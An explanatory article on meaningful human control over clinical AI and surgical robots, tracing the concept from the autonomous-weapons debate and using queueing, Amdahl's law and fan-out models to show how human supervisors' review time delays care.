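# Human supervisors and the speed of medical AI and robots under meaningful human control

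## What is meaningful human control, and why does it need time?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep real control of an automated system and real responsibility for it. They must have the time, information, competence and power to change what the system does, and others must be able to hold them responsible for the result. The idea comes from arguments about weapons. In medicine, it applies to robots and to clinical AI, software that reads images, predicts, recommends, writes or decides in patient care.

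The human supervisor of a medical AI system or robot is the person who approves its output, monitors its work or can override it. A radiologist signs a report that software has drafted, a pharmacist checks a dose that a program proposes, and a nurse monitors a triage tool. A surgeon stands by while a robot cuts bone, and a remote operator may watch a machine in another building. Supervision takes time that a hospital could use for something else, and patients often wait while it happens, but that time is also part of what makes supervision worth having.

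### From the fire button to a general theory

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The British government had told parliament that its weapons would always operate under human control. But its Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that only "a small technical step" separated an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor from one that fires based on its own sensor data, and that such an attack could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) criticised the gap between these two statements. Someone always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little.

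Article 36 wanted control over each individual attack. For that, the operator needs information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. The paper adds that control stops being meaningful once a weapon makes many attacks that each need "specific timely consideration". This matters a good deal for hospitals, because one operator can give only so much attention.

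The best-known example comes from Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum to diplomats meeting in Geneva that November. In it, a person presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Nothing happens without her, but she has no meaningful control, since she would press the button whatever the light meant. A doctor who clicks "approve" whenever a draft appears on the screen is in much the same position.

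*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a general account of such control that later writers on cars, robots and AI have taken up. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to go out and help someone but cannot do it fails the first requirement, and someone who acts after being brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and they apply both requirements to people and machine together. This gives them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

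Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. "Responds" has a strong sense here, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If the facts or the reasons had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to match. A run of correct answers does not establish this. For example, one classifier told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in the training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

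Tracing means that one can follow the system's behaviour back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who has a proper moral understanding of it. That person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what its use may cause, and that others may rightly blame her for it. She need not be present at the critical moment. A driver too drunk to control her car is still responsible for the crash, because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive.

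An AI system that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays satisfies tracking only if it flags a film because of the state of the lung. Suppose that most of the collapsed lungs in its training data had already been treated with a chest drain, which was visible on the film. The system could score very well by detecting drains, but it would then miss untreated patients, who need it most. Tracking also requires the system to respond to reasons as well as facts, so a department that fears a missed collapse more than a false alarm needs a system that errs towards flagging. Tracking does not have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work with probabilities, and say that people may have to set a threshold for how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

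The tracing condition concerns the staff. Suppose the developers know about the drains but assume that radiologists will catch the errors. The radiologist knows that her name is on the report, but nobody has told her about the drains, and after hundreds of correct flags she trusts the system more than she should. The developers understand the machine and the radiologist accepts responsibility, but nobody does both, so the condition fails even though the hospital has a signature for every film. The two philosophers describe the same failure among programmers and military commanders, and call it a responsibility gap.

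### In the loop and on the loop

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, gives the usual meanings of three common terms for a supervisor's position. A human "in the loop" takes a direct part in the process, a human "on the loop" oversees an otherwise automated process, and "off the loop" means that no human takes part.

In medicine, one way to tell whether a supervisor is in the loop or on the loop is to ask what happens when she does nothing. If she is in the loop, the system cannot act until she approves each output, so a drafted X-ray report stays in a list, the ward doesn't receive it, and care is delayed. If she is on the loop, the system acts by itself while she monitors it, so a robot keeps milling bone until she stops it, and her inaction lets errors through.

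Being in or on the loop does not guarantee control. DiNapoli remarks that it gives people some comfort that humans are ultimately accountable, but the person at the fire button shows that this comfort can be misplaced. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list ways a person can be present without having control. She may lack information or options. She may influence one part of the chain of events but not the part that matters morally. Or she may have the information and the button but be psychologically unable to respond properly in the circumstances. Having too little time is an obvious way this last failure can arise.

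### The time condition

*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019), which brought the concept into the operating theatre, makes the need for time explicit. It uses the word "meaningful" to exclude arrangements in which a human is nominally in the loop but only validates what the robot does, without "sufficient time and rationale" to make an informed judgement and act on it. Such validation can be called perfunctory approval.

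Their surgical examples show what a surgeon needs time to do. Some robots resist the surgeon's hand when an instrument nears a region that the software treats as forbidden. The surgeon must be able to override that resistance, which means noticing it, judging whether it is right for this patient, and giving the command in time. If the robot used machine learning to determine the forbidden region, she has to check it more often. When a robot proposes a whole plan for a task, she has to understand the reasons for the plan, compare it with the alternatives and decide "in due time".

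The amount of attention a surgeon needs to give also depends on the tissue. Ficuciello and colleagues contrast a robot that mills rigid, predictable bone with one that stitches intestine, which shifts with breathing and blood flow. A surgeon may watch both hands-free, under what looks like the same arrangement, but the soft tissue will require much more of her attention. No fixed number of seconds could therefore satisfy the condition for every device, or even for every device of equal autonomy.

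A NATO research group similarly defines meaningful human control as requiring that humans be able to make informed choices in enough time to influence the system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) report this definition in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, a study in which ambulance nurses worked with an AI agent on a simulated triage task. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, lists timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention, among the most basic requirements on which the weapons debate has reached consensus.

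What these versions share comes down to a comparison of two lengths of time. One is the time that the supervisor needs to take in the case, judge it and act. The other is the time that she has before the output takes effect. She has control only if the time she needs is no longer than the time she has:

time needed ≤ time available

When the supervisor is in the loop, a hospital can always allow more time for review by holding back the output, but the patient then has to wait. When the supervisor is on the loop, the speed of the machine and the disease determines how much time is available, and the supervisor has to keep up.

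### What the time costs

Three quantities describe how human supervision slows the work. Review time is how long a supervisor spends on one output. Waiting time is how long the output waits before the supervisor turns to it. Throughput is the number of cases that the machine and people together complete per hour.

An invented example shows how waiting time, review time and throughput are related. A system drafts an X-ray report in ten seconds. The draft reaches the radiologist's list at 2.00, she opens it at 2.40, and she spends three minutes on it. The waiting time is 40 minutes and the review time is 3 minutes, so the ward gets the result 43 minutes after the software finished. The software could draft 360 reports an hour, but a radiologist who spends three minutes on each can release at most 20, so faster software would not increase throughput.

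The hospital can reach 60 films an hour by cutting the review time to one minute. That is acceptable if one minute is enough to judge each film. But if each film takes three minutes to judge, the hospital has tripled its throughput by giving up the control it says it has. The record won't show this, because a signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer considered the film carefully.

Supervisors need time to meet the time condition, so saving that time may mean failing the condition. Speed and control can still be compatible. If the radiologist would need five minutes to read the film unaided and needs three to check a draft properly, the hospital saves two minutes per film and keeps its control. If a proper check takes as long as reading the film from scratch, the hospital saves no time. Which is true has to be measured, and the answer can differ from one task to the next.

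The time supervision takes also matters more when few people are qualified to do it. Ficuciello and colleagues point to the joining of tiny vessels and nerves, where automation is appealing partly because it could let less experienced surgeons offer operations that only a few experts now perform. But supervising the robot properly may require one of those experts, who would then still be busy while the robot does the stitching.

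### Control over what?

How much time meaningful human control needs depends partly on what "meaningful" describes, and authors disagree about that. It can refer to a qualified person, to the quality of the control, or to the kinds of decision that people ought to keep for themselves. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the term should pick out the right kind of control to avoid situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Van der Waa and colleagues say that no commonly accepted definition exists.

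The disagreement that most affects time is about what humans should control. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observes that Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", but that the phrase then spread without those last words. Some readers now take it to mean control over a weapon system as a whole, and others control over its critical functions. In a hospital, the equivalent choice is between controlling each report and controlling the reporting system. Controlling each report requires review time for every patient, whereas controlling the system mostly requires testing it, setting its limits and auditing it, much of which happens while no patient is waiting.

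Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the same dispute in the military. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that an operator must take a "near-time decision" on every attack. Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before launching an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since on their account control need not be close to its effects in space or time. But they don't believe existing procedures are good enough, because requiring a commander to understand a complex system does not ensure that she does. They also discuss airliners' collision-avoidance systems. The default policy is for the pilot to defer to the system in a split-second emergency, and much of her responsibility is to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow her to do what she ought to do.

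A hospital could reason in the same way and release some outputs unchecked because it did its checking beforehand. This is a serious argument against the view that meaningful control simply means a signature on every output. It is weakest when the reason to object appears only in the individual case, such as in an unusual image or a line of the patient's history that the software never received. Checking in advance cannot find these details, so someone needs time to review the case.

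## How has the literature on health discussed the inefficiency of human supervisors?

Writers on meaningful human control in health care have noted that human supervisors slow work down, but they have written very little about it. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (2023), a systematic review by Hille, Hummel and Braun in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, lists "process inefficiencies through human supervisors" among the main challenges of such control, with a count of five, but does not discuss them further.

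### What the review counted

Hille and colleagues searched five databases (Google Scholar, PubMed, ScienceDirect, Scopus and Web of Science) for texts published up to 27 September 2021 that contained the phrase "meaningful human control" and a word beginning with "health", "medic" or "clinic". They found 583 texts, and 398 remained after they discarded duplicates, texts they could not obtain, and texts in languages other than English and German. They then dropped those that mentioned health only as an example or turned out not to mention the concept, which left 39. A second search, through 84 AI ethics guidelines that Anna Jobin and colleagues had collected for a 2019 survey, added three. They report 42 records after removing one duplicate, although 39 plus 3 minus 1 is 41, a discrepancy that does not affect what follows.

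The 42 records date from 2016 to 2021, and more than 80% are from 2019 or later. Hille and colleagues marked 168 passages that dealt with meaningful human control and coded each under nine headings, such as who exercises the control, when, for what purpose and against what difficulties. Depending on the heading, they coded between 103 and 161 of the passages as "unspecified". In 28 of the 42 records, the discussion of the concept is only one or two paragraphs long.

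Two of the headings, who is in control and when, bear on time. Passages that specify who is in control usually name clinicians (25 passages), and far less often patients (5) or designers (4). But 146 passages are vague about when control takes place or don't mention it, and only 8 describe control that continues while the system is running. Hille and colleagues consider the work of Ficuciello and colleagues on surgical robots and that of van der Waa and colleagues on triage exceptions to the general lack of detail.

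One review concludes that health care has no robust concept of meaningful human control yet, and warns of two gaps. The theoretical gap is that nobody has worked out what makes control "meaningful" in medicine, where many people have a say and patients' preferences matter a great deal. The labelling gap opens when people treat "under meaningful human control" as a certificate that is enough to justify using a system. In a blog post about the review, *Outgrowing the infancy?* (2023), the reviewers call this "MHC-washing". Time pressure makes it more tempting, because signing takes a second and checking can take minutes. The reviewers propose three strands of research, on enabling, exercising and evaluating control. This would at least allow researchers to ask who gives clinicians the time to supervise.

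### Five passages out of 168

Under the heading of challenges, the most frequent codes are the opacity of algorithms (n=8), process inefficiencies through human supervisors (n=5) and transparency (n=5). The letter n counts coded passages. It doesn't count records, and it certainly doesn't count hospitals or delays. Five passages are 3% of the 168, and they could come from five different records or all from the same one. They may also overlap with the passages on opacity or transparency, since a passage could carry more than one code. (The counts under "purposes" add up to 169.)

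The figure is therefore almost useless for judging how serious the problem is. Even opacity, one of the most discussed problems in the ethics of AI, gets only eight passages. The numbers are low mostly because these texts rarely discuss any difficulty in detail. The search also selected only texts that use the phrase "meaningful human control", so it would have missed a study that timed radiologists as they corrected AI drafts unless the study used those words. The review shows that people who wrote about meaningful human control mostly ignored the time that supervision takes, but it can't show that health researchers in general did.

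It isn't even certain what the five passages are about. Hille and colleagues write of "the question of how to process inefficiencies through human supervisors". If "process" is a noun, supervisors cause inefficiencies in the process. If it is a verb, they have to deal with inefficiencies that arise elsewhere, for example in a system that raises too many false alarms. "How to" needs a verb, but "process inefficiencies through human supervisors" is the name of a code, and the names beside it, "algorithmic opacity" and "transparency", are nouns. It is therefore more likely that a noun phrase was fitted awkwardly into the sentence, and that the code means the delay and effort that supervisors add.

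Reading the passages that Hille and colleagues coded for inefficiency would settle the matter, but their article does not identify them. They quote a text on self-learning robots for opacity, but give no quotation, example or reference for inefficiency. Two of the texts they cite elsewhere are plausible candidates, though both are guesses. Ficuciello and colleagues allow that surgeons may have to give up meaningful human control in some emergencies, and another text argues for slowing AI down on purpose.

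### Slow AI

The second candidate is the source of the review's remark that designers can enable meaningful human control by "programming slow AI". Hille and colleagues cite a 2021 *State of AI Ethics Report* for this without giving the volume. The best match is the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), which includes the essay *Slow AI and The Culture of Speed* (2021) by Iga Kozlowska, a sociologist who worked on responsible AI at Microsoft. The term was already in use by 2020, when Jeremy Crampton of Newcastle University wrote a short manifesto for slow AI, as the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation recounts in *Slow AI*.

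Kozlowska starts from John Tomlinson's book on how digital technology has closed the gap between wanting something and getting it, and extends its argument to AI, which Tomlinson doesn't discuss. She doesn't object to fast software in general, and sees no reason why borrowing an e-book should take five clicks. But for decisions with serious consequences for people, including diagnosis and treatment, she wants designers to ask how much automation speeds up the activity and who gains or loses by it. One of her examples is Amazon, whose system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. This saved the supervisors' time, but workers could lose their jobs without anyone having looked at their case.

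Slow AI in this sense can compute quickly, but it then waits while a person interprets the result, checks with other experts if she wants to, and confirms the next step or overrides the system. Kozlowska writes that meaningful human control "often requires slowing it down". Hospitals usually put up with delay as a side effect, but here the designer adds it deliberately to give the supervisor time to think.

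Slow AI thus gives the supervisor more time, but it doesn't reduce the time she needs or give her any new information. The person at Article 36's fire button would gain no control if the button were first locked for a minute. The essay also includes no clinical case and doesn't estimate what a pause might do to a patient. An extra day does little harm when the decision is whether to dismiss a warehouse worker, but when a patient may be having a stroke, the delay itself can cause harm.

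### Time as part of care

Other writers on health also consider the supervisor's time well spent, for reasons specific to medicine. In a post about their paper *Primer on an ethics of AI-based decision support systems in the clinic* (2020), Braun, Hummel and Beck, two of whom later worked on the review, argue that software can help clinicians deal with uncertainty, but some will remain. They say meaningful human control then requires people, "in particular clinicians and patients", to deliberate about the remaining risks, and that the medical profession has to provide the competence and resources for this. A conversation between a doctor and a patient takes longer than a check of the software's output, but on their view medicine owes it to the patient.

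Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) give the fullest argument of this kind in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*. They criticize the review by Hille and colleagues for not specifying the conditions under which anyone would have meaningful control over medical AI. Santoni de Sio is one of the two philosophers behind the tracking and tracing conditions, and the paper's own answer begins with tracking. A system can respond to a patient's reasons only if those reasons reach it, and often they don't because nobody listens to the patient or believes her. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things. For example, a doctor commits it when he discounts a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate.

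One example is NarxCare, a system that American doctors and pharmacists use to see a patient's estimated risk of opioid addiction or misuse. Its makers have not fully disclosed how it calculates the score, but a long journey to a doctor or pharmacy can apparently raise it, which disadvantages people in rural areas. One hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of her high score, without giving her a chance to explain. Her record was later found to include medication for her pet. Hospital staff might have discovered this by talking to her, but not by studying the score for longer.

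Pozzi and Santoni de Sio write that time pressure and "a culture of efficiency" help make clinicians dismissive, and they think over-reliance on AI makes this worse. They also object to how institutions measure efficiency. If doctors write fewer opioid prescriptions, the system counts as efficient, even though some patients who lose their medication may turn to illegal drugs or kill themselves. They draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different spheres of life have their own standards, so a hospital that judges care mainly by its cost is using the wrong standard.

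This changes what should count as an inefficient supervisor. Ten minutes of listening to a patient are a loss if a clinic counts only cases per hour, but they may be the most useful part of the review if it counts how patients fare. A proper judgement then includes hearing the patient, so it takes longer than comparing a score with a record. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio don't claim this for every task, and say that the patient's testimony may matter much less in radiology.

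The argument explains persuasively what the time is for, but a clinician who listens longer to one patient keeps other patients waiting, and those patients have moral reasons too. More time would also not be enough to restore control in the NarxCare case. Doctors who prescribe opioids despite a high score risk legal liability and even losing their licence, so a doctor with an hour to spare would still have good reason to do what the score suggests.

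### The hardest task, or a badly designed job?

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a book chapter that surveys AI in general, states the trade-off most directly. It calls balancing a system's autonomy with human intervention the "most challenging task" for meaningful human control. It describes this as a paradox of efficiency and safety, in which too much intervention takes away the speed that made the system attractive and too much autonomy leaves people unable to stop its mistakes.

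One explanation for the difficulty of human supervision is the timing of interventions. In fast systems such as self-driving cars and industrial robots, a person may have seconds or milliseconds to act. If the system decides a great deal by itself, the supervisor will often intervene too late, but if it decides very little, the constant requests for decisions will make her tired and slow. Designers can limit the speed or scope of the system's decisions to what a supervisor can follow, as in Kozlowska's slow AI, but this loses some of the system's value.

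Unclear responsibility makes human supervision even less efficient. Liu and Xu write that many companies protect themselves either by making users confirm every transaction the AI recommends or by disclaiming all responsibility in the service agreement. Liu and Xu reject both approaches. The first is more relevant to hospitals. Constant confirmation takes up everyone's time and may still produce only perfunctory approval.

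Yet the same chapter gives a reason to doubt that the paradox is unavoidable. It endorses a framework by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman in which human control and automation are separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of both. This seems to conflict with the "inverse relationship" that Liu and Xu describe between how often people intervene and how efficiently the system runs. The two claims are compatible if control doesn't always require frequent intervention. A surgeon who sets good limits before a robot starts, and has a stop button that works, may have more control than one whom the robot interrupts every thirty seconds. How far this is true of clinical work is an empirical question, and the chapter's ranking of the balance as the hardest task is based on judgement rather than measurement.

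People who work with AI in health care tend to describe the problem as a lack of preparation and support for supervisors. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a qualitative study of AI safety in health care, uses the term "supervisory degradation" for inadequate organisational support for supervising. Participants wanted basic training in how to "read an AI", as doctors learn to read an X-ray, and systems that let clinicians override an output or add information to it. One pointed to the difference between "how to use a device versus how to supervise a system". Some thought supervision might require fundamentally re-examining clinical work.

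If they are right, some of what looks like slow supervision is time that untrained people lose to awkward software. Better training and design could recover that time, but the supervisor would still need time to look at the case, and a hospital that takes supervision seriously has to schedule it into someone's working day.

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) are harsher in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, arguing that human-in-the-loop oversight in health care functions more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. One of their three reasons is that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from meaningfully questioning an algorithm's output. These constraints presumably include a shortage of time. The other two reasons have little to do with speed. The paper argues that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and that a model of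 oversight that assumes one neutral reviewer misses harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. A slower review by the same reviewer would not catch those harms, so on this account human review can add delay without protecting patients from them.

### A reason to loosen control

Some of the literature instead responds to the inefficiency of supervision by allowing for less of it. Kabata and Thaldar, in *Human in the loop requirement and AI healthcare applications in low-resource settings*, describe several models of human involvement, including one that leaves people out of the loop altogether. The grounds for that model are a lack of expertise or skills, or people's inability to respond effectively in "time-critical operations". Even the best-staffed hospital cannot supervise an operation case by case if it is too fast for anyone. A lack of expertise is a, staffing problem,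 since a suitable supervisor could do the work but the clinic doesn't have one. A rule that a specialist must approve every output might then mean that the clinic's patients get no output at all.

Some members of the public also see the appeal of letting AI work without a human supervisor. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant said it would worry them if a system made decisions with no human overseeing it, "but that is the point of having the system, not so?" Another wanted a person always in the loop in critical fields such as health care, but would let automated systems run independently in lower-stakes fields if people could intervene after an error. These individual remarks don't show how common either view is.

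Liu and Xu would similarly grade control by risk. They would let AI decide by itself in routine, low-risk work such as data entry, require supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to people where the risk is high, as with surgical robots. This saves time in low-risk cases, but urgent medical cases are often high-risk, so the rule may require a human decision for the patients whom delay would harm most. Ficuciello and colleagues, by contrast, make an exception for emergencies. Choosing between the two approaches requires knowing how long the supervisor would take and how the wait would affect the patient.

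## How does a human supervisor slow a system down?

A supervisor can delay care by much more than the minutes she spends on each case. Her review limits how much time a faster machine can save, and other cases wait while she is busy. She can watch only a few machines at once, and before she can step in on one, she has to work out what is happening. The clinical numbers in this section are invented to show how these delays arise.

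### A faster machine with the same reviewer

Suppose a case takes ten minutes, six to prepare the result and four to check it. If an AI system prepares the result instantly, the case still takes four minutes, so the work goes at most 2.5 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors. If a share f of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

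speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is 0.6. A system that prepares results ten times as fast as a person cuts the case to 4.6 minutes, and further software improvements can save at most another 36 seconds. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents, with human thinking as the part that stays slow. More agents can do more routine work in the same time, but they don't speed up the thinking a person has to do.

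Preparing a result faster saves very little time if that step was only a small part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which engineers spend 20% of their time producing a candidate design. A tool that does this 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast tool would make it only 1.25 times as fast.

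According to the same paper, real work rarely happens strictly one step after another. A radiologist can check one film while the software drafts the next, which shortens the total time without reducing anyone's work. But if a draft is ready at two in the morning and she starts at eight, faster drafting saves no time.

### Cases wait for the reviewer

A reviewer who spends five minutes on an average case can clear 12 an hour, so she seems to have time to spare when only 10 arrive. But cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, and she can't use a quiet quarter of an hour at nine o'clock to check the cases that will arrive together at ten. The simplest model of such a queue has one reviewer, random arrivals at a steady average rate, and review times that are mostly short but occasionally long. In that model the mean time from arrival to sign-off, in hours, is

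1 / (12 − cases arriving per hour)

With 10 arrivals an hour, the delay is 30 minutes, of which 25 are waiting and 5 are review. With 11.5 arrivals an hour, it is two hours, so 15% more work makes the delay four times as long. With 12 or more, the queue keeps growing.

| Cases sent for review per hour | Mean review time | Mean time to sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 11.5 | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
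| 11.5 | 4 minutes | about 17 minutes |
| 3.45 (30% of 11.5) | 5 minutes | about 7 minutes |
| 3.45 (30% of 11.5) | 10 minutes | about 24 minutes |

The third row shows why managers press reviewers to hurry. If the reviewer takes four minutes per case instead of five, she can clear 15 cases an hour, and the average patient gets the result more than an hour and a half sooner. The formula does not account for anything she misses by hurrying.

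The hospital could instead send her only 30% of the cases and release the rest immediately. The mean time for the cases she sees, including waiting, would then fall to about seven minutes if they took no longer to review than average. They probably would take longer, because a sensible rule would send her the unusual or ambiguous cases, and she may need to look up the patient's history or ask a colleague about these. If each review took ten minutes, the mean time would be about 24 minutes.

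Long reviews matter so much because everyone behind them waits too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model review with a more general formula, in which the mean waiting time is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the simple model above, c² is 1. If every review took exactly five minutes, c² would be 0, and the waiting time at 11.5 cases an hour would fall from 115 minutes to about 58.

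AI can make the work less predictable even as it shortens the average task. Most drafts need only a quick check, but an error that the reviewer misses may need a long repair later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulated examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With an AI draft, the reviewer spends half an hour on it, 15% of tasks come back for more work, and the average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it, which cancels the nine minutes saved. In this example, AI shortens the wait only if more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, when people working by hand are already under heavy pressure.

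If a department has more work than it can handle, its queue will grow until something changes. AI can help if checking a draft and repairing any missed errors takes less staff time on average than doing the case by hand, and if enough cases go through the AI system. Suppose 13 cases arrive each hour, and each takes five minutes by hand or four with AI. One person can keep up only if more than five of the 13 go through AI.

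Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate which drafts a reviewer should check if she weighs missed errors against the delay to everyone in the queue. The busier she is, the riskier a draft has to look to be worth checking. In one simulation they made risky drafts more common, which also lengthened the queue, and the risk of error at which checking became worthwhile rose from about 11% to 33%. She would then pass a draft with a 25% chance of error without checking it, though she would have checked it before. This result doesn't depend on laziness or misplaced trust in the machine, but it comes from a model and was not observed in real reviewers.

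There is some evidence that queueing models describe hospitals reasonably well. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) applies them to software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's reading list. The software doesn't make the radiologist read faster, so shorter waits for some patients mean longer waits for others. With 10 cases an hour and the five-minute reviewer, moving one case in ten to the front cuts the mean wait for those cases from 25 minutes to under 5 and raises it to about 27 for the rest. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) studied such software for scans of suspected blood clots in the lungs. The time saved in practice depended on how the radiologists worked, and it agreed with the predictions of a queueing simulation.

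### How many machines can one person supervise?

A supervisor on the loop doesn't have to approve each output, but the machines still compete for her attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe this competition with two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot goes on working acceptably after a person last attended to it. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time she needs to deal with it when she returns. The number of robots that she can operate, which they call fan-out, is

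fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose a robot that delivers medicines around a hospital works alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. One person can operate five such robots. That number rises to nine if the neglect time doubles to 16 minutes or the interaction effort halves to one minute. A robot that stitches soft tissue under constant watch has a neglect time close to zero, so each one needs its own surgeon.

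The real number is likely to be lower than the formula suggests. With five delivery robots, the supervisor has no free time, so whenever two need her at once, one has to stop and wait. Even with three robots, if each needs her a fifth of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need her at once about 10% of the time.

Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots, as Olsen and Goodrich warn. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide this effort into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling both take longer with more robots. If this raises the effort from two minutes to four, one person can operate only three delivery robots.

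Supervisors also tend to step in earlier than they need to. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by measuring how long simulated robots ran without help. The estimates were too high because users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, or gave them short tasks because they didn't trust them with long ones. A clinician has even more reason to check early if a mistake could injure a patient.

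Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can also raise neglect time by making the robot slower. One person could then supervise more robots without getting more work done, so a hospital that counts robots per supervisor should also count completed tasks.

### The supervisor has to catch up

When a system calls for help, the supervisor has to understand the situation before she can decide what to do. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, a study of driver assistance, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) distinguish between noticing the important facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. A failure at any stage can lead to the wrong action or to none. They add that people always need some time to interpret a warning.

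A doctor might supervise software that adjusts ventilators in another building. After an alarm, she needs 30 seconds to find the patient's data and see what has changed, 60 seconds to work out why, and 15 seconds to give a command. That takes 105 seconds in total, so she will be too late if the patient can safely wait only 90. A hospital would miss this problem if it tested only whether she could reach the override button in time.

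Inagaki and Sheridan compare warning a driver with braking automatically. A warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects the danger, detects that the driver hasn't reacted, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the two detections. In an example with invented figures, if each detection succeeds 95% of the time, independently, and drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings, then warnings prevent about 63% of the accidents and automatic braking about 90%.

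A false alarm does more harm when the machine acts on it, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Delaying a medical alarm can likewise make it more reliable, but it leaves the clinician less time to respond.

Automation can also make it harder for a supervisor to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the classic industrial arrangement, in which the machine handles normal operation and the operator is responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator therefore has to step in when the situation is hardest to understand. According to earlier research summarised by Tan et al., passive monitoring can reduce people's awareness of the situation and keep them from taking over in time. A hospital that frees a supervisor from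 routine cases may therefore save time on most days but lose some in an emergency.

### When is a check worth the wait?

A check is worth making if the errors it catches would do more harm than the correct outputs it spoils and the delay it causes. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, s the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides, and H the harm done by one wrong result. Before counting delay, the average gain per case is

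gain = H × (e × c − (1 − e) × s)

Dividing this gain by the harm that each hour or minute of delay does gives the longest average delay that the check can justify.

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors but makes 0.5% of the correct outputs wrong, and each wrong result does 100 units of harm. The reviewer prevents 1.2 units of harm per case and causes 0.49, for a net gain of 0.71 units. If delay does 0.5 units of harm an hour, the review benefits patients overall as long as the average delay is under 1.4 hours. If delay does 1 unit of harm a minute, the limit is 43 seconds, so a five-minute review makes patients worse off on average, even if it starts as soon as the output arrives.

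Whether a check is worth making also depends on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose each hour of delay does 0.5 units of harm. When 10 cases arrive each hour, her check is worth making, because the 30-minute delay does 0.25 units of harm. When 11.5 arrive, the delay grows to two hours and does a whole unit of harm, so the check does more harm than good. If she hurries at that rate and takes four minutes per case, the delay does only about 0.14 units of harm. The check is then worth making even if she catches 40% of the errors instead of 60%, since the gain is still 0.31 units. If she catches only 30%, the gain falls to 0.11 units and the check is no longer worth making.

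Better software makes checking less valuable, since there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that a reviewer could wrongly change. With this reviewer, checking does more harm than good once fewer than about 0.8% of outputs are wrong, even if it takes no time. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its reviewers wrongly change correct outputs, as well as how many errors they catch.

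Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose a similar calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares the expected value of each choice, based on how often the person or machine misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones. The break-even rule compares a machine alone with a machine plus a reviewer, and it adds delay, which Sheridan and Parasuraman don't list as an input.

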